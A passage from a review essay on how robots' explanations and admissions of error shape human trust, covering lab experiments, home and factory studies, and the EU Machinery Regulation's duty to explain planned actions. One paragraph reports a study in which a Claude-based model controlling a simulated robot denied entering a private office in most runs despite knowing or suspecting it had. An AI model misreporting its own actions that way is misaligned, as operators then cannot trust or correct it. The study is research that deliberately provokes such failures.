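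The confidence figures also made people feel they understood how the robot decided, though the figures contained no information about its reasoning. Wang and colleagues find this concerning, because a teammate who knows only that the robot is 60% sure cannot tell a technician which sensor to replace. People who saw the sensor readings had a chance to work that out.

In a 2018 follow-up, Wang, Pynadath and colleagues varied the robot's body and how it responded to its own errors, alongside explanations that expressed its uncertainty in numbers. Changing the body or the response could affect people's trust without helping them judge whether the robot was right about the next building. Pynadath, Gurney and Wang (2022) came closer to studying adaptation. Their robot learned which actions to choose from the rewards that followed earlier ones. Its explanations used decision trees to show how it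 chose, and the researchers report that these explanations helped. Trust is harder to calibrate when a robot learns, because a teammate's rule, such as ignoring the robot when it is less than 75% sure, goes out of date as the robot improves.

### A robot that gives warnings about itself

Alhaji, Prilla and Rausch (2021), in *Trust Dynamics and Verbal Assurances in Human Robot Physical Collaboration*, studied shared work like that at the cabinet bench. Thirty-two people wore a headset that showed a virtual robot arm in the real room, and worked with the arm to remove the covers from five electric-car batteries. The person carried each battery to the robot and told it which of the four screws to loosen. The first battery had only normal screws, and each later one had more rusty screws than the last. The researchers told participants that the robot could always handle normal screws but its behaviour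 with rusty ones was uncertain. They also warned that a misplaced screwdriver could make a battery explode.

In the first half of the experiment, the robot said nothing about its abilities. Each person worked once with a reliable robot that loosened every screw and once with an unreliable one that failed at the rusty screws. The unreliable robot did not adapt. It got stuck, didn't bring screws to the bin, and finally drove its screwdriver into the fifth battery, which exploded. People rated their trust from 1 to 7 after each battery.

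| Trust after the fifth battery | Reliable robot | Unreliable robot |
|---|---|---|
| Worked with the reliable robot first | 6.12 | 3.06 |
| Worked with the unreliable robot first | 5.88 | 2.31 |

Trust fell more sharply after failures than it rose after successes. People who began with the reliable robot rated their trust in it at 5.62 after the first battery, and four more batteries without a mistake raised that by only half a point. People who began with the unreliable robot also saw it handle the first battery without a mistake. If their trust also started near 5.6, it then dropped by more than three points.

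Part of this difference comes from the scale, since a rating of 5.62 can rise by at most 1.38 points but fall by 4.62. The explosion just before the last rating must also have contributed. A rating of 2.31 could be undertrust, because the robot had loosened every normal screw correctly. A well-calibrated partner would have trusted it fully with the normal screws and hardly at all with the rusty ones. One overall rating cannot show whether people made that distinction.

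In the second half, the robot said "I can" or "I cannot" before it started on a rusty screw, but gave no reason. In one run these statements were true, and in the other the researchers reversed them. Half of the participants worked with the reliable robot in both runs, and the other half worked with the unreliable one. True statements preserved trust when the robot kept failing, but the accuracy of its statements made no difference to trust when it succeeded.

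This is fairly good news for calibration, because a robot that said "I can" and then failed got less credit than one that admitted its limits beforehand. People could compare each statement with the result a few moments later, whereas the riverbed robot's partners had to wait until the mission was over.

Alhaji and colleagues conclude that assurances are redundant when a robot is reliable. They may be, but false warnings could still do harm that doesn't show up in trust ratings. A worker who hears "I cannot" from a capable robot will probably loosen the screw by hand. The experiment could not test this because participants had to let the robot go ahead whatever it said. Some hesitated after "I cannot", which suggests that the warnings would have affected reliance if participants had been free to act on them.

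While trust was growing, it was related to how reliable, dependable and predictable people found the robot, and to their faith in its future abilities. None of these relationships appeared while trust was falling. If this result holds up, a robot may need different explanations after a failure from those that helped it gain trust.

### Admitting the same mistake again

The puzzle-solving robot of Tabatabaei and colleagues also made mistakes without adapting, although it corrected some of them. It failed in three of the six puzzles. Eighteen participants saw the same failure each time, and the other 36 saw a freeze, a misplaced piece and a failed grip once each. Three different faults suggest wider trouble than a repeated fault, which people can blame on one part of the robot.

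Average trust fell from 6.66 out of 7 to 5.69 after the first failure and changed little after that. Whether the failures were the same or different made no significant difference to trust (p = 0.36). According to the paper's abstract, varied failures reduced both trust and perceived intelligence more than repeated ones, but the only significant difference was in perceived intelligence after the second failure. The experiment had only six people for each kind of repeated failure, so it could easily have missed a modest effect on trust.

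The severity of the previous failure affected trust. Tabatabaei and colleagues conclude that a severe failure damages trust more when it follows a mild one, because people have come to expect only mild failures. But the effect of one failure's severity did not depend significantly on the severity of the other (p = 0.19), so this claim remains unproven.

When the robot had misplaced a piece, admitting the failure gave participants useful information. One participant said that the robot's unacknowledged error "made me believe I was analysing the puzzle wrong". The participant blamed themselves for the robot's mistake, a mild form of overtrust that an admission would have corrected.

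Admitting a 15-second freeze, by contrast, did not raise trust. Many people had taken the pause for normal processing, and the researchers suggest that calling it a failure may have made it seem worse. If the freeze really was a fault, that would be a reason to report it anyway.

The benefit of the vague apology, which named no fault, is harder to interpret. Participants rated how reliable, consistent, competent and skilled the robot was. After a failed grip, the robot that apologised vaguely had performed no better than the silent one and did not fix the problem. People may have been right to rate it higher for noticing its own fault, or the apology may have softened their judgement. The results fit both interpretations because the robot spoke only when it had failed. A robot that sometimes apologised after a correct move would help to separate them.

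The robot's manner also affects how people respond to its errors. *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026) reports that mistakes made people more suspicious of a humanoid robot, especially if it was an expressive conversation partner. The study measured brain activity, hormones, opinions and behaviour. George Mason University's summary, *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it*, says that the more engaging robot had the most to lose. This robot, too, made errors and did not adapt. If people lose more trust in one robot than in another after the same errors because of its manner, they are adjusting their trust partly for the wrong reason, since an expressive face does not indicate how often a robot fails.

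### Following a lost robot into danger

People may also stop doubting a robot when doubt is most needed. In a virtual-reality study led by the University of California, Merced, nearly three in five people followed a robot into mortal danger after it had got lost and admitted its mistakes, according to the Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger*.

*화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다* (홍, 2026), a Korean news report, describes an experiment in which a robot guided about 300 university students through a detailed virtual copy of a real laboratory. The robot took two wrong turns and acknowledged both. Then a simulated fire or shooting began. The researchers added warm air and the smell of smoke to the fire, and recorded screams and breaking glass to the shooting. The robot announced that it was an emergency and told the students to follow.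 Fifty-nine per cent walked past a safe exit or hiding place towards the flames or the gunfire.

A robot with a humanlike body led 69% of its followers the wrong way, compared with 49% for a robot without one. The humanlike robot was no better at navigating, so the difference of 20 percentage points came entirely from its appearance. Students who generally liked robots were also more likely to follow.

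When the robot shut down, every student escaped or hid, so they were able to look after themselves. The researchers argue that extreme stress narrows people's attention and strengthens their instinct to stick with others, which is dangerous when people treat a fallible machine as a well-meaning companion.

There are less alarming explanations for why at least some participants followed the robots. The Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes a 2016 experiment in which people in a mock building fire followed a guide robot that had proved unreliable, some of them after hearing that it had broken down. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists reasons the researchers considered. Participants may have known they were safe, wanted to be polite, or thought they had to follow the robot to complete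 the experiment. The Merced students could have had the same thoughts. Their escape after the shutdown doesn't rule this out, because a robot that has switched off is no longer giving instructions.

The Merced robot erred and did not adapt, and it gave no reason when it called on people to follow. The study therefore provides strong evidence of overtrust but little about explanations. Both news reports describe a robot that admitted its mistakes, and neither mentions one that stayed silent, so we cannot tell from the 59% whether the admissions made people more or less willing to follow. The robot also did not lead anyone to safety in the emergency, so there is no rate of justified following from which to calculate discrimination.

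The admissions should have been useful, since a guide that has got lost twice may well get lost again. In the 2016 experiment, people declined to follow the robot only when it made errors during the emergency, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture. People may treat earlier errors as belonging to an earlier task. An admission that named the cause could connect those errors to the current task. "I went wrong because my map of this floor is out of date" implies that the robot is still lost, whereas "I made a mistake" suggests that the problem is over.

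General warnings about a robot's limits do not seem to be enough to prevent misplaced trust. In another Merced experiment, people with simulated control of an armed drone had to decide whether to fire at a target, and a robot gave them random advice. The researchers told them that the robot had limited abilities and could be wrong. UC Merced's *Study: People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI* reports that about two-thirds still let it change their minds. A warning that applies equally to every piece of advice cannot help anyone pick out the bad advice. People should have ignored the robot because its advice was random, but the warning left open the possibility that it was usually right.

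### Informing people or persuading them

The scout's explanations improved people's decisions, whereas the riverbed robot's reason raised trust as much when it was false as when it was true. The main difference is probably whether the message changes when the robot is wrong. The scout's confidence fell when its sensors disagreed, which its teammates could notice, but the riverbed robot's message stayed the same.

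A study without robots offers suggestive support for this interpretation. Cohen and colleagues (2026) found that people caught 16.2% of an AI system's errors when they read fluent explanations and 37.5% when they saw confidence figures. The overall difference across the study's conditions was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055), and even with confidence figures people missed most of the errors. A confidence figure also isn't essential, since the scout's teammates made about as many correct decisions with sensor readings.

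Experience with the messages also matters. The scout's teammates saw the result after every building over three missions, so they could learn what a low figure meant for that robot. Alhaji's participants also saw each screw succeed or fail. The students in the burning laboratory had seen only two errors before they had to make a single urgent choice. A stated confidence of 79% would mean little to someone who had never seen how often the robot was wrong at that level, and might wrongly reassure them.

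The Merced students did not use an exit that was right in front of them, so people may not be careful even when caution is as easy as it was for the scout's teammates, who lost only a minute by wearing the gear. Stress and lack of time can probably stop people from using even clear evidence against the robot. In that case, a better explanation would help less than a rule agreed beforehand, such as always taking the nearest marked exit.

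All of this assumes that the robot reports its own evidence honestly, which robots run by general-purpose AI models may not do. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five of Anthropic's Claude models in six everyday situations. The models were nearly always honest when they answered written descriptions of the situations, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations. One model, Fable 5.1, denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 simulations, although it knew or suspected that it had done so. The researchers designed these tests to provoke failures, so the figures do not measure how often this would happen in ordinary use. Still, the results show that engineers need to check a robot's explanations while it is acting, because honest answers in a written test may not carry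 over.

Even an honest robot may have no evidence of its mistake. If the scout in the invented example had only its camera, it would state a 90% chance of safety every time it saw nobody, whether or not the camera was broken. The same software and the same sentence would then persuade people without helping them tell good advice from bad. The second sensor makes the explanation informative, provided it does not fail in the same way as the camera.

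If the robot at the cabinet bench has both a camera and a depth sensor, it can say, "The camera shows a pallet, but the depth sensor detects nothing there." The worker then has a good reason to check for the pallet before accepting the brackets.

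## Field studies, workers' views and legal duties

A warning that two sensors disagree is useful only to a worker who hears it, understands it and has time to check. Laboratory conditions usually make all three easy. Researchers have also studied explanations in people's homes and in settings closer to factory work, but these studies are small and mostly record what people say they want.

### A fetching robot in eight homes

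In *When to Explain*, Love, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) took a household robot to eight older adults (five men and three women, average age 82) who lived independently in two sheltered housing schemes. Caregivers had told the researchers that fetching things would be a useful job for a robot, so the team programmed a wheeled, one-armed Stretch robot to search room by room for an object and bring it back.

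Each person asked for an object five times. The researchers caused a failure on two of the trips and varied what the robot said at each stage.

| Trip | Problem | Before setting off | On the way | On return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Described its planned route | | Stated the outcome |
| 2 | None | Warned of what might go wrong | Gave progress updates | Stated the outcome |
| 3 | Could not grasp the object | Confirmed the request | Gave progress updates | Stated the outcome |
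| 4 | Could not reach its destination | Confirmed the request | | Described where it had been |
| 5 | None | Confirmed the request | | Described where it had been |

The study was about failures, but some of the progress updates explained what the robot intended to do. For example, "I haven't found the cup yet, I will try the dining room next" gives both the robot's next move and the reason for it.

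At home, people generally wanted the robot to say little and get on with the job. They were more interested in details after a failure, mainly because they might be able to act on the cause. One participant wanted to hear that an obstacle had stopped the robot from grabbing an orange, so that somebody could check it. This is encouraging for calibrating trust, because a person who checks for the obstacle will find out if the robot's explanation was wrong.

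On the last trip, the researchers tried to find out how people thought the robot made its decisions. Participants showed little interest. They knew where they kept their belongings and would rather have told the robot where to look. One asked whether naming the bedroom in the request would make the search faster. A robot's account of its search may therefore be most useful for prompting people to correct the search, even if they never understand the robot any better.

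Six of the eight participants later met in two focus groups of three. One group favoured longer explanations, partly because a talking robot was company, though one member objected to the robot repeating a request before carrying it out. The other group wanted explanations to be as short as possible, or absent, even after a failure. Some people had changed their minds. The participant who had asked the researchers at home not to "overwhelm me any further" now liked hearing the robot talk. The one who had wanted to know about the obstacle now worried that waiting for explanations would make some people nervous.

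Love and colleagues conclude that people form these preferences while using and discussing the robot, rather than arriving with settled ones. That is plausible, but one persuasive speaker can easily sway a group of three. The trips also came in the same order for everyone, so some of the impatience with explanations may have come from the length of the session. Before the session, the interviewer told people that the robot might fail and that the researchers wanted to know how it should explain failures. People might have reacted differently to an unannounced failure.

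The researchers did not measure trust, and no group saw the same failures without any message from the robot, so the study can't show whether explanations raised trust or made it more accurate. Stated preferences are a poor substitute for a measure of trust. Someone may want the robot to talk more because they enjoy its company, even if they don't trust it to carry a full cup. People who trust it completely may also prefer silence.

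People's actions can be ambiguous too. One participant complained that the robot was so slow that they had been about to fetch the mug themselves. A researcher who counted only takeovers might have recorded this as distrust, but the complaint was about speed.

*Exploring Older Adults' Perceptions of Trust in Human-Robot Interactions* (Falcon, Hu and Rogers, 2026) found that standard trust measures did not fully capture how older adults trust an assistive robot at home. It recommends asking about particular functions and situations. Participants disagreed about how much errors damage trust, but thought it mattered how often the robot made them and how serious the consequences were.

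### Text and lights at the assembly bench

Pro²Future's *Adaptive Explaianability for Human-Robot Collaboration in Manufacturing* (2025) describes a study much closer to the cabinet worker's situation. The Austrian research centre had people work with an industrial robot on a simplified assembly job. To make participants uncertain, the researchers had the robot occasionally pause, deliver the wrong part or make a movement that was hard to interpret. They asked participants to think aloud, interviewed them, and recorded their heart rate and pupil size.

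Participants wanted to know the robot's current status and get guidance suited to the situation, and they preferred simple formats such as short text prompts and light signals. According to Pro²Future's *Adaptive Explainability in Human-Robot Collaboration*, a shorter account of the same study, they wanted this guidance most when something unexpected happened.

These preferences make sense for a workshop. Text stays on the screen until the worker has finished aligning a hinge, while a spoken sentence is gone in a few seconds. A worker can notice a light even when a drill is running, but a light cannot explain much. An amber lamp could signal that the order of parts has changed, and the worker would still need a few words, such as "Pallet blocking panels", to know what to check. The two could work well together, with the light attracting attention and the text giving the cause.

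The evidence for these preferences is thin, though. The study was done in a laboratory, and Pro²Future doesn't report how many people took part or whether any of them worked in a factory. It also gives no results from the heart-rate and pupil measurements. Those would be hard to interpret, because a faster heartbeat can indicate surprise or effort as well as distrust. Pro²Future published the study as a project "success story", and there appears to be no scholarly paper on it.

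Pro²Future also states that adaptable explanations can significantly improve trust and efficiency. An interview study without a comparison group cannot show this. Participants might have liked a reassuring green light just as much even if the robot had brought the wrong part.

### What longer workplace studies could add

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have followed workers over many shifts with a robot that explains its changes of behaviour. Stiber and colleagues' coffee robot ran for about three weeks, but it served customers rather than sharing a job with them. The gap is serious because several features of ordinary work could change how effective explanations are.

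Noise can make a robot's explanation harder to hear at work than in a laboratory. Love and colleagues had trouble setting their robot's voice to a suitable volume even in quiet homes. In a workshop, a worker might hear the word "panels" but miss the word "blocked". Workers may also be less attentive, because someone who has come to a laboratory to work with a robot will probably listen to it, whereas an employee may be talking to a colleague or trying to meet a deadline.

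An experiment that lasts an hour can't reveal how workers respond to explanations repeated over weeks. Suppose a robot changes its order of work 40 times in a shift and takes six seconds to explain each change. The explanations take four minutes altogether, but they interrupt the worker 40 times. By the second week, the worker may have stopped listening, and would then miss the one message that mentions a slipping gripper.

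A long study without a comparison group would still not show whether a robot's explanations had taught workers which of its changes to accept. Suppose workers overruled 20% of the changes in the first week and 5% in the eighth. The explanations may have caused the fall, but workers might also have learned by watching the robot, or grown tired of checking. The robot's software may have improved, or the most sceptical workers may have moved to another station. A comparison group whose robot gave no explanations would help to distinguish these causes.

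Studies without a comparison are better for discovering what to test. For example, the older adults wanted to tell the robot where to search, but an experimenter who compared only different explanations would never have given them the chance.

### The duty to communicate what and why

Some manufacturers will soon have to build explanations into their machines, whether or not this evidence improves. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets health and safety requirements for the design of machinery and applies from 20 January 2027. Section 1.1.6 of its Annex III covers machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate at varying levels of autonomy. Where relevant, manufacturers must design such a machine to communicate its planned actions to operators in a comprehensible way,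 "such as what it is going to do and why".

These words describe an explanation of intention almost exactly, but "such as" introduces examples, so a manufacturer might argue that giving the reason is optional. The duty also applies only where the corresponding hazard exists. If the state of the art does not allow a manufacturer to achieve the aim in full, the machine must come as close as possible. The maker of a robot that runs on a language model might cite this limit to defend explanations that do not reliably report the cause of the robot's decisions.

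It is also unclear which robots the duty covers, because the regulation's definitions do not include "self-evolving". The preamble refers to machines that can learn new actions and become more autonomous, so a robot that has learned to bring the brackets first because its worker prefers that is probably covered. A robot that avoids a pallet using software that never changes may not be, although its worker is just as surprised and needs a reason just as much.

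The rules benefit "operators", meaning the people who install, operate, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move the machine. The worker at the cabinet bench would presumably qualify, but a colleague walking past would not. The European Union also excludes machinery specially designed for military use, most road vehicles and many household appliances. A real version of the riverbed robot or the self-driving car would therefore fall outside the rules, and a home robot that fetches things might too, depending on how regulators classify it. Robots lawfully on the market before 20 January 2027 can stay there under the previous rules, so many workers will probably keep using machines without this feature.

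Lawmakers have since amended the regulation without changing this duty or its starting date. The most relevant amendment is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026. It instructs the European Commission to add requirements for high-risk AI systems to Annex III, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. These systems include AI that performs a safety function in a machine, such as a camera system that detects people. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would make further changes, but these concern digitalisation and common specifications.

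*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, notes that harmonised standards on AI are not yet available under the regulation. Such standards turn a general requirement into technical steps that a manufacturer can follow. Without them, each manufacturer has to decide what makes an explanation comprehensible and how to show that it is.

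### How the duty compares with the evidence

The law and the experiments are fairly consistent on timing. An action is "planned" only until the robot carries it out, so the legal duty seems to require explanations in advance. In the experiment by Du and colleagues, for example, passengers trusted a simulated car more when it explained its actions beforehand.

The duty does much less to ensure that people trust the robot the right amount. A factory robot that explained itself as the riverbed robot did would apparently comply, although that explanation supported trust just as much when the route was impassable. The law's examples do not include the confidence figures and sensor readings that helped the scout's teammates catch its mistakes. Manufacturers do not have to test whether operators accept sound changes and reject unsound ones.

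The duty's purpose helps to explain the omission. The European Union lists it among ergonomic principles for reducing operators' discomfort, fatigue and stress. An explanation could reduce stress by calming people who ought to be worried. Under the same principles, manufacturers must avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration, so making workers verify every reason a robot gives would fit the law poorly. Explanations that show when checking is worthwhile would reduce the strain on workers and help them trust the robot the right amount.

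There is also a good argument for keeping physical safety independent of trust. Manufacturers must first remove hazards through design where they can, then add protective measures, and only then inform users of the remaining risks. The regulation requires control systems that stop a machine from dropping what it holds. The maker of a robot with a slipping gripper would therefore have to keep the panel from falling on the worker, not just program the robot to mention the problem. These duties protect people even when they misjudge the robot, but do not help them notice that it has brought the wrong part.

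Overtrust could still matter legally. A manufacturer has to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that the instructions do not intend but that may result from readily predictable human behaviour. People followed unreliable robots in several experiments, so it would be hard to call such behaviour unpredictable. It is less clear whether accepting a robot's mistaken change of behaviour counts as misuse, since the definition does not mention trust or reliance.

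The regulation also requires a record that might help engineers check a robot's stated reasons. When self-evolving machines use software for safety functions, they must be able to record data about safety-related decisions and keep it for a year. But the records are only for proving compliance to a national authority that makes a reasoned request, so workers and researchers cannot count on seeing them. The records may not cover the cabinet robot's decision, because choosing brackets over panels is not usually a safety function.
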